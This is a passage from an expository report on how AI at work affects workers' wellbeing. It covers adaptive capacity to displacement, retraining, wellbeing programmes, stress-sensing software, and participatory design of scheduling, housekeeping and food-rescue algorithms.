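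Such a study would have to be very large to detect effects as small as those in the German draft. As a rule of thumb, a comparison of two equal groups needs about this many people in each:

n = 16/d²

Here d is the effect size in standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.2 requires about 400 people per group, but detecting an effect of 0.04 requires 10,000, and more if people in the same workplace tend to give similar answers. One employer with 1,000 staff could therefore learn whether a tool clearly helped or harmed them, but measuring a small effect on the whole workforce would require many employers working together, or a national statistics office.

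## The case for strengthening workers' own capacity to cope

It may take years to establish how AI affects the average worker's wellbeing, and people have to work with it in the meantime. One response is to make workers more resilient, with skills that other employers want, savings to live on between jobs, and ways of coping with stress. The main argument for this is speed, since an employer can install new software in a week but a law or a collective agreement can take years. In a report for OpenAI, *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU*, Richmond (2026) observes that the technology is improving rapidly while firms and workers need time to adapt. This observation can be right even though OpenAI benefits if others do the adapting.

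Workers also keep their resilience when they change jobs. A receptionist who helps design her clinic's booking software gains little from doing so if the clinic later cuts her job, but she keeps her skills and savings.

### Who could recover from losing a job to AI

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, estimated which workers could best handle such a loss. They call this adaptive capacity, meaning the ability to move to another job at little cost to one's welfare. Their index covers 356 occupations with 95.9 percent of the American workforce, and has four parts:

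- Savings that people can get at quickly, minus unsecured debts. Homes, businesses and vehicles don't count. People with savings can search for longer instead of taking the first offer.
- Transferable skills, meaning how closely an occupation's skills and activities match those of other occupations, especially large or growing ones.
- The density of jobs in the places where the occupation's workers are.
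- The share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score. One study found that Americans aged 55 to 64 who lost their jobs were 16 percentage points less likely to find work again than those aged 35 to 44.

The researchers measured how far each occupation was from the average on each part, in standard deviations, and gave all four equal weight:

A = (W + S + D − O)/4

Here W is savings, S is skills, D is job density and O is the share of older workers. They then converted A to a percentile rank from 0 to 100. A score of 14 means the occupation's average worker has more adaptive capacity than 14 percent of American workers. The table lists these scores beside a common measure of each occupation's exposure to language models.

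| Occupation | AI exposure (%) | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries (except legal, medical and executive) | 59 | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50 | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62 | 23 | 831,000 |
| Information security analysts | 54 | 97 | 179,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60 | 100 | 385,000 |

Most workers who are highly exposed to AI are well placed to cope with losing their jobs, largely because they have more savings. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million have an above-average capacity to adapt. But 6.1 million of them, or 4.2 percent of all workers, are in the bottom quarter for that capacity. About 86 percent of this group are women (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*). The group's share of the workforce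 is highest in college towns and state capitals, where universities and governments employ many clerks.

A slight change in method could move millions of people out of the group of 6.1 million, because the three clerical occupations in the table account for five million of them and two of those occupations score just below the cut-off of 25. Another version of the study, with 300 occupations, puts only 3.3 million people in the group. Clerical workers are the worst placed in both versions, so that finding deserves more confidence than either total.

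The index also relies mainly on evidence from local layoffs, where other employers still wanted the same skills. If AI replaced secretaries, clerks and receptionists all at once, they would compete for the same few openings. Manning and colleagues note that the index leaves out job insecurity and the loss of meaning and identity that can follow a layoff, which also matter for wellbeing. It also doesn't measure what workers who keep their jobs want from AI. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes separate research that asked 1,500 workers how much human involvement they wanted in each of their tasks.

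### Whether retraining pays

Governments can pay to train workers whose jobs are exposed to AI. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues examined 1.9 million periods of job training funded by an American federal programme between 2012 and 2024. They compared trainees with similar people who had asked for help but received only job-search assistance. For workers from highly exposed occupations, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022–2024. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that office clerks were among the most common of these trainees, along with cashiers and customer-service representatives, so the results are directly relevant to the group with the least adaptive capacity.

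Most of the gain from retraining came from moving to jobs with less exposure to AI, according to a 2025 draft quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025). People from exposed occupations who aimed for AI-intensive jobs gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training. In the draft, the gains came mainly from recent years, when employers were shortest of workers. Retraining may therefore work worst in a slump, when the most people need it.

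*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) is less encouraging about the same programme. It draws on more than 23 million records from 2017 to 2023 and concludes that participants rarely moved into work less exposed to automation. Many went back to their old field. Their pay often rose, but some of the increase may have been recovery from an unusually low point, as with the volunteers in the AI scribe pilots.

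Hyman and colleagues partly avoid this problem because their comparison group was also looking for work. But people weren't randomly assigned to training, and those who took it may have been more determined or better able to go without pay for a few months. Both studies measure success by pay and occupation, so they don't show whether retrained workers were less stressed.

### Mindfulness, stress courses and apps

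For people who keep their jobs, many employers offer help with the stress itself. Fleming's *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions* used a survey of 46,336 workers in 233 British organisations to compare those who had taken part in such programmes with colleagues who had not, and found that participants appeared no better off. The programmes included mindfulness, resilience training, relaxation classes and wellbeing apps, and were not specifically a response to AI.

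The survey is far larger than most trials, and it covers programmes as ordinary employers run them. But like the Nordic survey, it covers a single point in time, and stressed people may be the most likely to sign up. If they start at 6.0 on a ten-point wellbeing scale, while their colleagues average 6.5, a course that raises their wellbeing by half a point will leave the two groups looking identical, and the course will seem useless. The bias could also run the other way, since contented people with time to spare may be more likely to sign up for yoga. The survey makes large benefits across all these workplaces unlikely, but it can't rule out modest ones.

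Earlier studies generally found more benefit from these programmes. In *Estimating effects of individual-level workplace mental wellbeing interventions*, Fleming objects that many of those studies had weak methods, too few participants or conditions unlike those in most workplaces. Both sets of results could be right, since a well-taught course may help volunteers in a trial while an app that an employer offers to everyone does very little.

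### How platform workers cope together

Workers also build resilience without help from an employer. *Resilience through resistance*, by Williams and Rani, combines published research with surveys that the International Labour Office (ILO) conducted between 2017 and 2023. The surveys covered taxi drivers, couriers, freelancers, domestic and beauty workers, and people who do small online tasks. Williams and Rani argue that platforms first attract workers with bonuses and flexible hours, then tighten algorithmic control once workers depend on them. Workers protect their wellbeing by getting round the new rules or fighting them.

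About 28 percent of app-based taxi drivers and 33 percent of couriers belonged to social media groups about their work, and more than three-quarters of those members exchanged messages several times a week. Members shared tips on bonuses, routes and dangerous areas. One driver in Chile said, "We support each other and we are less stressed."

At Urban Company, an Indian home-services platform, beauty workers posted screenshots of their earnings in different areas to work out how the algorithm set their pay. Those who didn't want a job could offer it to a colleague who needed the money instead of declining it and risking a penalty. Both workers gain from this, whereas an Amazon picker who dodges a bad route leaves it for someone else.

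Other tactics are riskier. Some freelancers in poorer countries disguise their location to get better-paid tasks reserved for people in richer countries, or buy an account from someone who has done so. If the platform closes the account, the buyer bears the loss. Refusing badly paid jobs is safest for workers with high ratings, who need the tactic least. Dasgupta (2026), in *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, writes that workers can resist such systems only "partially and unevenly".

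Open protest can achieve more, but few workers join in. In the ILO surveys, about 9 percent of taxi drivers and 3 percent of couriers had taken part in a protest or a collective log-off, and roughly two-thirds of them had not yet got what they wanted. After demonstrations in New Delhi in 2021, Urban Company accepted 12 of its workers' 13 demands, including a cap on commission and some penalty-free cancellations. But according to case studies Williams and Rani cite, it also punished some protesters by sending them no work, though their accounts stayed open. Managers joined WhatsApp groups to identify the members.

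These surveys probably overstate how connected platform workers are, since the ILO recruited some respondents through Facebook and others at places where drivers gather. They also don't compare stress between group members and people who cope alone. Still, the resilience they describe depends on workers knowing and trusting one another, so a meditation app can't provide it.

### Software that watches for stress

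Some employers are interested in software that detects strain. It can estimate a person's stress, job fit or mood from typing, calendars, emails, webcam images or wristband data, though European Union law bans most emotion recognition at work. The software might suggest that an employee take a break. Depending on the design, her manager might also see her working hours, and the personnel department might see company-wide averages.

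Kawakami, Chowdhary and colleagues (2023), in *Sensing Wellbeing in the Workplace, Why and For Whom?*, showed illustrated stories about such tools to 33 people, divided equally among those who set company policy, those who build AI and other office workers. Some saw benefits. One participant had kept working while ill with typhoid because they had taken on so many projects, and thought an early warning might have helped. Another, from a culture where mentioning such problems was shameful, liked the idea of an app that would raise them with a manager. If the data showed a whole team working late, the manager could use it to ask for another employee.

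The same data could also hurt people. A manager who sees that an employee is working long hours might refuse her a project she wants, or give a bonus to a colleague who is online all evening but gets little done. Software meant to detect stress can't distinguish tiredness caused by work from tiredness caused by a teething baby, and a false warning that an employee is struggling may itself cause her stress.

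Employers could reply that nobody has to use the software. In *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?*, Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues (2023) tested that reply with 15 people, mostly in small focus groups. Participants imagined an optional app called Amellio, which would collect data from their work computer and a wearable sensor, and which managers encouraged them to use. The researchers judged consent by five conditions taken from work on sexual consent.

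| Consent should be | Obstacle that participants described |
|---|---|
| Freely given | The person encouraging them has power over their job, and many Americans get health insurance through work |
| Reversible | Software usually asks once and makes it hard to change one's mind |
| Informed | Workers don't know who will use the data, or for what |
| Enthusiastic | People often accept data collection only as the price of a service |
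| Specific | They must share everything or lose the tool |

Better software could solve some of this by asking about each kind of data separately and reminding people that they can withdraw, but it can't change who has power over whom. The researchers suggested that workers first discuss their concerns with a manager and a developer, but one participant said this would mean "outing yourself as someone with concerns". Another, who was autistic, would not have told a manager about the concerns that mattered most.

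Both studies asked small groups about imaginary products, and most of the 33 interviewees worked for organisations with more than 10,000 employees. Warehouse workers, who may be easier to replace, would probably find it harder to refuse such a tool. Workers could more easily accept a tool as help if it kept all its data on their own phones, although if it ran on a work computer, the employer might still see who had opened it.

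### Changing the worker or the job

The main objection to resilience as a remedy, raised in the study of Canadian emergency workers, is that it blames individuals for strain their employers cause. If a warehouse raises its quota and offers a mindfulness app, the app doesn't make the work any easier. One of the people Kawakami and colleagues interviewed compared wellbeing software to "putting band-aids" on deeper problems. In *Study finds no evidence that individual-level mental health interventions improve employees' well-being* (2024), Fleming argues that "organizations have to change the workplace and not just the worker". Fleming's survey doesn't prove that changing the workplace works better. Proving that would take experiments, such as a trial of staff committees in warehouses.

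Defenders reply that employers can support individual workers and also change how work is organised. *Estimating effects of individual level workplace mental wellbeing interventions* (2023) notes that NICE, the body that issues British health guidance, supports access to mindfulness and yoga for all workers but tells employers not to substitute such programmes for organisational change. The two approaches also solve different problems, since redesigning a secretary's job, however well, won't help her if the job disappears.

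Savings and skills can even improve the job a worker already has. Jiang and colleagues found that AI exposure lengthened the working week much less where vacancies were plentiful. Someone who can afford to leave is in a similarly strong position to refuse extra work. But secretaries and clerks have the least of this protection, so a policy that relied on workers' own resources would most help people who are already secure. An office clerk would be better off with both a say in how new software sets her workload and paid time to train for another job, because she can't know which she will need.

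## The case for designing AI with the workers who will use it

Paid training may get a clerk out of a badly designed job, but someone else will then have to do it. Supporters of participatory design want to improve the job itself by letting workers help design the software they use. They make two main arguments.

One reason to design AI with workers is that they know things designers don't. A hotel housekeeper knows that a room guests have just left takes far longer to clean if nobody has cleaned it for four days, and that if it is on another floor she will have to push a heavy cart there. A designer who never asks her may treat all such rooms as equal work and build software that gives every housekeeper the same number of rooms, even when some rooms take much more work.

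The other is the normative argument that people deserve a say in what governs their work. In *Scandinavian Design*, Ehn bases it on the democratic ideal that everyone should have an equal part in decisions about their own life, and wants to extend that ideal to factories and offices.

These arguments can lead to different kinds of participation. A designer can learn much of what a housekeeper knows by interviewing her, but an interview gives her no power over the result. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*, mention another reason to involve workers: people who take part have more realistic expectations and resist change less. Employers may want these benefits without wanting to share any decisions.

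### Unions that investigated computers for themselves

Participatory design began in Scandinavia, where the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided in 1970 to commission its own research on computers at work. Nygaard and Terje Bergo (1975) describe this work in *The Trade Unions* as the first major research project in Norway that a union conducted without employers.

The project ran from 1971 to 1973. According to Ehn, the researchers at first planned to study some computer systems, survey the union's goals and draw up demands. But the union had no settled goals for computers, and its members couldn't apply the findings in their factories. The researchers then had union members lead the work. At four workplaces, groups of members chose problems they knew from their own jobs, met at least twice a week for two or three hours, and called on the researchers for help. One group evaluated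 a production information system that its company was developing, and another proposed a new way to organise an assembly line.

The metalworkers' project led to rules that employers had to follow, though it built no software. After a first local "data agreement" in 1974, the national federations of unions and employers signed a central one in April 1975. Management had to tell union representatives about new computer systems in language non-specialists could understand, before putting its decisions into effect, and let them see the documentation. Many workplaces elected "data shop stewards" to deal with such matters. The terms Ehn quotes gave workers information and a chance to comment, but no veto.

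A Swedish project called DEMOS soon showed that committee seats could give workers little influence. The state railways wanted a computer system to plan work at a locomotive repair shop in Örebro. The system would break each repair into timed steps, such as fetching two tools, crawling into position and removing a pin, much as Amazon's scanners now direct warehouse pickers. Management put union representatives on its project groups, but the groups discussed technical details and never the basic question of how to plan the work. The union therefore set up its own investigation with help from researchers, and demanded that management stop the system until the two sides had agreed on its design and use.

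Management accepted and appointed new planning groups that included repair workers. The groups proposed that everyone learn every stage of a repair and that teams plan their own work. The union saw this as proof that the shop could do without the system. Ehn's team did not evaluate the long-term results. A report a decade later attributed better relations partly to the agreement that followed, but also mentioned a new managing director who shared much of the union's outlook.

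### A newspaper system made of cardboard

These projects convinced some researchers that unions could influence how an employer introduced a system but had little choice of systems while vendors designed them all for managers. In 1981 the researchers began UTOPIA, a project with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union to design new tools for laying out newspaper pages and processing images. About 15 people took part, including graphic workers and computer scientists.

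The researchers first tried to describe the work with diagrams of information flows, but the graphic workers found these too abstract. Mock-ups worked much better. Bødker, Ehn and colleagues recall wooden mice, cardboard laser printers and paper menus in *Co-operative Design*. With these, a graphic worker could lay out a page as if at work and notice what was missing, without first having to describe the skill. This supports the argument from workers' knowledge, since much of what the workers knew came out only when they did the job.

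The UTOPIA team wrote a specification for the Swedish computer supplier Liber, which built a pilot system that several newspapers tested. Liber ran short of money and sold the rights to a company interested mainly in image processing, and newspapers never adopted the full system for regular use. However, the historian Lundin (2011) reports in *Designing Democracy* that unions used the project's published requirements when negotiating with employers about new technology. Lundin also cites an observer who noted in 1990 that far more graphic workers had kept their occupations in Sweden than in English-speaking countries. Swedish unions were unusually strong, though, so UTOPIA may explain little of this difference.

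UTOPIA depended on conditions that few workplaces could reproduce. State agencies provided most of the money, Liber was state-owned, and the newspapers involved were sympathetic. Ehn, who led the project, concedes that even in Scandinavia, businesses did not usually give workers, union staff and researchers the time and money to design together for so long.

The UTOPIA project served some workers better than others. Women known as perforator typists keyed in journalists' articles and stood to lose this work once journalists had their own computers. Researchers on the project discussed how the typists might take over some of the graphic workers' tasks, but Bjerknes and Bratteteig found little sign of this in the work agreements that UTOPIA approved. They conclude that the project supported skilled graphic workers at the expense of women and unskilled men. Designing with workers can therefore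 still harm those left out of the design process.

Nearly 20 years later, Bødker and colleagues, who took part in the Scandinavian efforts of the early 1980s, write that these contributed to important changes in laws and agreements, but that work "did not really become more 'rewarding'" at the time. The admission is more credible because they had good reason to remember the projects fondly.

### Teaching a scheduler what workers want

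Cardboard mock-ups are less useful for designing scheduling software, because the most important part is the hidden rule it uses to rank schedules. In *Participatory Algorithmic Management* (Lee, Nigam and colleagues, 2021), 25 shift workers, mostly in fast food and shops, used a trial web tool to build that rule themselves.

Each worker built two of what the researchers call worker wellbeing models. One predicts which schedules that worker would prefer. The other predicts which of two colleagues the worker thinks should get a shift. Interviews with other shift workers and managers helped the researchers decide what to include. For schedules, this included total hours, the time and length of shifts, and whether they fell on the same days each week. For fairness, it included reliability, performance, seniority and whether someone had received fewer hours than they wanted. The method then had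 four steps:

1. The worker chose the features that mattered and rated the importance of each.
2. The tool showed pairs of schedules, and the worker chose one from each pair. On average, workers compared 28 pairs of schedules, and 34 pairs of colleagues for the fairness model.
3. The program estimated how much weight each feature must have had to produce those choices.
4. The worker saw both sets of weights, the model's accuracy and five examples in the order the model ranked them, and kept whichever weights seemed right.

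Suppose a shop worker uses a simpler version to compare two shifts by notice, rest and pay, each rated from 0 (terrible) to 1 (ideal). Shift A is a Saturday evening that her manager offers her the day before. It pays extra, but follows a late shift on Friday. Shift B is a Tuesday morning at normal pay, and she has known about it for two weeks.

| Invented figures | Shift A | Shift B | Weight she states | Weight estimated from her choices |
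|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Rest | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Pay | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A shift's score is the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by its weight. With the weights she states, shift A wins:

A = (0.2 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.4) + (0.6 × 1.0) = 0.72

B = (0.2 × 1.0) + (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.66

But when she compared pairs of shifts, she often gave up money for more notice. With the weights estimated from those choices, shift B wins easily:

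A = (0.4 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.3 × 1.0) = 0.50

B = (0.4 × 1.0) + (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.79

To estimate such weights, Lee and colleagues used logistic regression. It assumes that people usually choose the option with the higher score, and do so more reliably when the gap is large. The probability that she chooses B is:

P = 1/(1 + e^−(B − A))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 percent, and if B is two points ahead, it is 88 percent. The program looks for the weights that make her actual choices most likely. The table's weights add up to 1 to make them easier to read, but the program's own weights can be larger, which allows larger gaps between scores.

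Similarly, one participant who worked in retail first said that her total hours and working the same number of days each week mattered most. After comparing schedules, she agreed with the model's ranking, which put working only on weekdays first and total hours second to last. Participants also wanted very different things. Of the 18 who worked as cashiers, six ranked cashier work as their favourite task and five as their least favourite. A manager who designed one worker-friendly schedule for everyone would therefore disappoint many of them. Participants agreed much more about fairness, and most put reliability and performance first.

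The fairness models predicted 84 percent of choices correctly, but the schedule models predicted only 56 percent, barely better than chance. For schedules, ten of the 25 workers kept the weights they had stated instead of those the program had estimated. Lee and colleagues think that scheduling preferences are more complicated than their model allowed. In the example, enough pay can always make up for lost sleep because the model adds the scores together. Someone who would never accept less than ten hours between shifts needs a model with a fixed limit. Workers also paid more attention to whether the weights looked right than to the model's accuracy, so they could approve a model that predicted their choices badly.

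Participants said the exercise had helped them understand what they wanted, and one planned to raise it with her manager. Lee and colleagues see this as empowerment, but it came from a single session. Some of the workers' problems also didn't require AI to solve. One man's manager kept scheduling him on days he had said he couldn't work, which a shared calendar might have prevented.

No employer used the models to schedule anyone, so the study can't show whether they would improve anyone's working week. The models also can't give everyone the morning shift when too many people want it. Three fast-food managers who saw the tool suggested taking turns, so that different people got their preferred shifts each time. If an employer used the participants' fairness rules instead, who got those shifts would often depend on reliability, which could count against a parent whose childcare falls through.

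IFOW, the British institute behind the Pissarides Review, raises further questions about privacy, about who is accountable for mistakes, and about models that go out of date. For example, a student who wanted weekend shifts may want weekends off after having a child. *The Algorithm and the Crowd* describes a scheduling system that would let workers give feedback as well as state preferences, and would make scheduling decisions more transparent. Workers were highly satisfied with it, but it too was a prototype.

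### What hotel housekeepers would change

Scheduling software mostly determines when people work, but other software directs them throughout the day. For *Designing for Wellbeing*, Spektor, Fox and colleagues (2023) worked with a union to study an app that assigns rooms to hotel housekeepers, which they call UpKeep to protect the identities of the participants and the vendor. Between 2020 and 2022, 75 unionised housekeepers, all women, took part in workshops, interviews or design sessions. Five who knew the app especially well each had two individual sessions to suggest changes and then discuss mock-ups of them.

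Before UpKeep, housekeepers got a list of rooms on paper and cleaned them in any order. Some changed all the beds first and then went back to do the bathrooms. In most of the participants' hotels, the app set the order. It could send a housekeeper across several floors with a 400-pound cart, and one woman said pushing hers made her back ache. Supervisors could add urgent rooms without explaining why. One housekeeper got into trouble because the front desk entered a request an hour late, and the record made it look as if she had ignored it for that hour.

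UpKeep also had advantages. Housekeepers could report missing linen without running between cupboards, and some used the app's count of "credits", the points that measure a day's room cleaning, to show that they had done their share. They therefore wanted to change the app rather than get rid of it, and Spektor and colleagues grouped their ideas under three aims. "Self-efficacy" here means being able to make decisions about one's own work, which is close to autonomy.

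| Aim | Proposed changes | Possible drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy | Choose the order of rooms; record why a room is unfinished; show when they are busy with a task outside the app | Reporting a problem can give a colleague more work |
| Transparency | Explain urgent rooms; show whether a supervisor has read a message | More messages to handle, and more data that managers could use for surveillance |
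| Workload | Show how long a room has gone without cleaning and how far away it is; stop supervisors from exceeding the union contract's limit on rooms | A fuller record of the work could also help managers track people's movements |

Housekeepers had suggested that urgent rooms should arrive as requests they could accept or decline, but they changed their minds after seeing the mock-ups. They thought that anyone who declined would risk her job and leave the room for a colleague to clean. They thought they were more likely to have a real choice about overtime.

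None of the new designs went beyond mock-ups. All five women in the design sessions wanted to choose the order of their rooms. UpKeep already had this feature, but most hotels had not switched it on. In some hotels, unions had already achieved more than the design sessions did by getting management to stop the app from assigning housekeepers rooms outside the blocks they knew well.

Spektor and colleagues did not interview managers, so they couldn't establish why hotels left the feature off. They suggest it may have cost extra or that managers needed training. The study also didn't measure stress. Many participants were union activists who understood the app well, and housekeepers who struggled to use it might have asked for something simpler.

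### Gig workers' own data and tools

Gig workers usually can't ask a supervisor to change a setting, and they see little of how a platform's algorithm works. Zhang, Boltz and colleagues had gig workers explore how they imagined the algorithms worked, then design alternatives around their own experiences and wellbeing. This can produce useful ideas even if the workers' guesses are wrong, but evidence from their own jobs would make it easier to tell which problems are real.

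One driver can't tell whether a bad week came from the algorithm or bad luck, but many drivers together might. Suppose 200 drivers pool their trip records and find that after declining a trip, they typically wait 12 minutes for the next offer instead of four. They could then propose letting every driver decline three trips a day without a longer wait, and use the records to estimate who would gain. A worker data collective would let them keep pooling records and set the rules for who may see them. The beauty workers at Urban Company pooled information informally when they compared screenshots of their earnings.

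The same data about workers can support either a demand for better conditions or another appeal to personal resilience, depending on how a tool uses it. Spektor and colleagues mention WeClock, which workers can use to record skipped breaks, overtime and uncounted tasks. That record could support a complaint, although someone with authority would still have to act on it. *Co-Designing Alternatives for the Future of Gig Worker Well-Being* (Hsieh, Karger and colleagues, 2023) describes a research tool that shared ride-hail drivers' health data with their partners, partly to make them more aware of long hours. Drivers tried it, but it was designed to change their behaviour rather than the platform's.

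Hsieh and colleagues also held their own workshops with eight gig workers, seven regulators and worker advocates, and five platform employees. They showed participants a quick series of illustrated problems and possible solutions, rather than workers' data, and asked who should act. Participants suggested changes in labour law and cooperation between platforms as well as new technology. The study produced proposals but did not include any deployment. Some of gig workers' needs have little to do with algorithms. Food couriers in New York, for example, campaigned for access to toilets, and some restaurants still turned them away after the city passed a law.

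Workers can also use tools without the platform's agreement. Turkopticon is a browser add-on for Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for clients. It displays workers' reviews of clients on the site, so that others can avoid clients who pay badly or reject good work without paying. Unlike most of the designs above, it went into real use, and Hsieh and colleagues describe it as widely adopted. A later tool, Dynamo, helped the site's workers organise collective action.

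Turkopticon can give workers more control over whom they work for, but it can't raise a client's pay or overturn a rejection. It also depends on workers sharing what they know. Hsieh and colleagues cite research in which gig workers' social media groups struggled to build a common identity, partly because sharing a good strategy could help a competitor. Warning others about a bad client carries less of that risk, which may help explain why workers were willing to write reviews.

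### When AI advises, decides or directs

Most of these examples involve software that directs or schedules people, but AI agents can have other roles at work. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), whose authors include the lead researcher on the scheduling study, draws on workplace interviews of about 90 minutes each with 16 American workers about AI systems their employers had already deployed. These workers' needs depended on who made the decision and who had to answer for it.

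| AI's role | Who decides | What workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, such as software that flags problems on a scan | The worker, who is also responsible for the result | Warnings about when the AI may be wrong, in more or less detail depending on experience |
| Arbiter, such as software that approves or refuses loans | The AI, but the worker has to explain the decision to the customer | Reasons the customer can use, and a way to add missing facts |
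| Manager, such as software that allocates shifts or tasks | The AI's choice is the default, and workers must justify departing from it | A view of patterns over time, and people with whom to discuss and challenge them |

The arbiter role was especially awkward for bank staff. One loan officer had to apologise to a customer because he couldn't explain why the software had approved one person and refused a friend in very similar circumstances. Others had seen it refuse people bankrupted by a medical emergency or natural disaster, and could do little to correct it. The researchers call this "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that a worker still has to answer for a decision the AI now makes.

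An explanation of one decision may be of little use to workers whom AI manages. A crew member at a restaurant chain wanted to know why the same colleague was always at the bar, and an answer would have to show weeks of assignments and the rule behind them. He also missed talking to managers and colleagues, which happened much less once the system assigned the work, and a clearer screen would not solve that.

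In design sessions with the same participants, bank staff designed explanations for customers instead of for themselves, including what a customer would have to change to get a different decision. A radiologist designed one explanation for experts and another for trainees. A designer who assumed that the person using the system was the only audience would probably have missed both needs. However, these designs were prototypes, and workers had little say in the systems their employers deployed.

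Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these problems are. The AI's three roles also largely matched three fields of work: doctors used assistants, bank staff dealt with arbiters, and the rest worked under managerial systems. Doctors may have kept more authority as much because of their professional status as because of the AI's role. Comparing bank staff who could overrule a loan system with others who couldn't would better separate the two explanations.

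Employers could also ask workers what they want before choosing an agent. Shao and colleagues developed the Human Agency Scale for this purpose and applied it to 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Its five levels range from full automation to tasks where human control is essential. The scale measures preferences without deploying anything. It could help a developer avoid automating work that people want to keep, but a rating for one task can miss effects on the rest of the job. A bank employee might be glad to let AI assess loan applications without realising that she would have to explain its refusals.

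Lee, Lee and Mutlu therefore suggest that before deploying AI, organisations should establish where it will be used in the chain of decisions, who will answer for its output and what those people will need. Workers could help answer all of these questions, but may need to do so more than once. In the scheduling study, some people changed their minds about what mattered after comparing a few dozen imaginary schedules. Workers could also change their minds after several months with a real AI agent, so an employer that consults them only before buying it may end up with a system designed around preferences they no longer hold.

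## Designing AI with underserved communities

A hotel housekeeper who wants a better app knows which company to complain to, and her union can speak for her. People who rely on donated food have no employer to bargain with and no elected representative. A charity may use software to choose which food pantry gets the day's bread, but the people who eat it don't work for the charity and may not know the software exists.

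People in underserved communities may have little time to take part. An employer can release staff for a workshop during the working day, but a parent with two jobs has to give up an evening and find childcare. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, note that invitations to take part typically miss the people who are worst off, such as those who read with difficulty, don't have time to look for opportunities or don't know the right people.

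People who do hear about a project may have good reason to distrust it. In the 1920s, British officials ruled parts of Africa through local chiefs, which made colonial orders appear to have local consent. A more recent grievance is "parachute research", in which academics enter a community, collect data that helps their careers and leave. People who have seen this may want to know what they will get in return before they answer questions.

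### From choosing a problem to keeping the right to stop

Community-engaged design tries to settle these matters before anyone writes code. Suppose a university and a tenants' association want to use AI to deal with damp and broken heating in a block of flats. The work would have five steps:

1. Choose the problem together. The university may want to predict which flats will become damp, while the tenants already know which ones are damp and want proof that the landlord ignores their complaints. If the tenants join only after the university has won its grant, it may be too late to change the aim.
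2. Pay people for their time, and cover childcare, travel and interpreters.
3. Agree who owns the data. Photographs of damp walls could help tenants in court, but a landlord could also search them for signs of an unauthorised lodger.
4. Build the system together, with tenants trying early versions on real complaints.
5. Keep the right to stop. Tenants must be able to withdraw their data or end the project without losing anything they depend on.

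These steps can conflict with the way universities work. Researchers can't promise the tenants control over their data if a funder requires them to publish it. Stopping a project also becomes harder as it goes on, because by then the researchers have salaries to pay and papers to write.

### A charity's algorithm that counts votes

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Its dispatchers used to choose a recipient for every donation, and each handled more than 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and a fifth of the organisations received 70 percent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would reduce the dispatchers' workload and distribute food more fairly. But donors were often in wealthier areas, so sending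 more food to poor neighbourhoods could mean longer drives for volunteers.

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year designing the algorithm with 23 participants from the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. As in Lee's later study of shift workers, a program learned each participant's priorities from choices between pairs of options. The options were possible recipients, which differed in travel time, local poverty, when they last received a donation and other features. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules. Ten of them preferred the model learned from their choices, and five preferred their own rules.

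When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations, and a Borda count combines the rankings. With m options, the option in position k on someone's list gets this many points:

points = m − k

With four options, the first choice gets three points and the last gets none. In the invented example below, a dispatcher, a volunteer and a pantry worker rank four places that could take a carload of bread.

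| Invented example | Dispatcher | Volunteer | Pantry worker | Total, equal votes | Total, weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner pantry | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 181 |
| Church kitchen | 2 | 2 | 2 | **6** | 178 |
| After-school club | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 103 |
| Shelter | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 72 |

The church kitchen wins when all votes count equally, although it is nobody's first choice. Counting only first choices would have produced a three-way tie. The Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable, and in the real system the top 12 recommendations often included no group's first choice.

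The participants in Pittsburgh did not want equal votes, however. On average, they gave 46 percent of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24 percent to recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. They reasoned that staff knew the whole operation best. The last column of the table applies these weights, leaving out donors:

Corner pantry = (3 × 46) + (1 × 19) + (1 × 24) = 181

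Church kitchen = (2 × 46) + (2 × 19) + (2 × 24) = 178

The dispatcher's favourite now wins. A vote can therefore include everyone and still give the organisation in charge most of what it wants.

### What the Pittsburgh study found

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations that the charity had handled over five months in 2018. When dispatchers assigned the donations, the half of organisations that received least got about 5 percent of them. The algorithm would have given them about 20 percent. It would also have sent more food to poor areas and shortened the median trip from 6.15 to 5.5 miles, so the expected conflict between fairness and distance did not appear.

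Participation may not explain this improvement. Dispatchers tended to remember organisations they had recently used, and almost any program that searched the full list would have avoided that habit. Even choosing eligible recipients at random spread donations more evenly than the participants' algorithm did, though without favouring poorer areas. The researchers would have needed to compare the participants' algorithm with one that engineers had designed alone to isolate the effect of participation. They also used past records, so they couldn't observe whether volunteers would accept the new trips.

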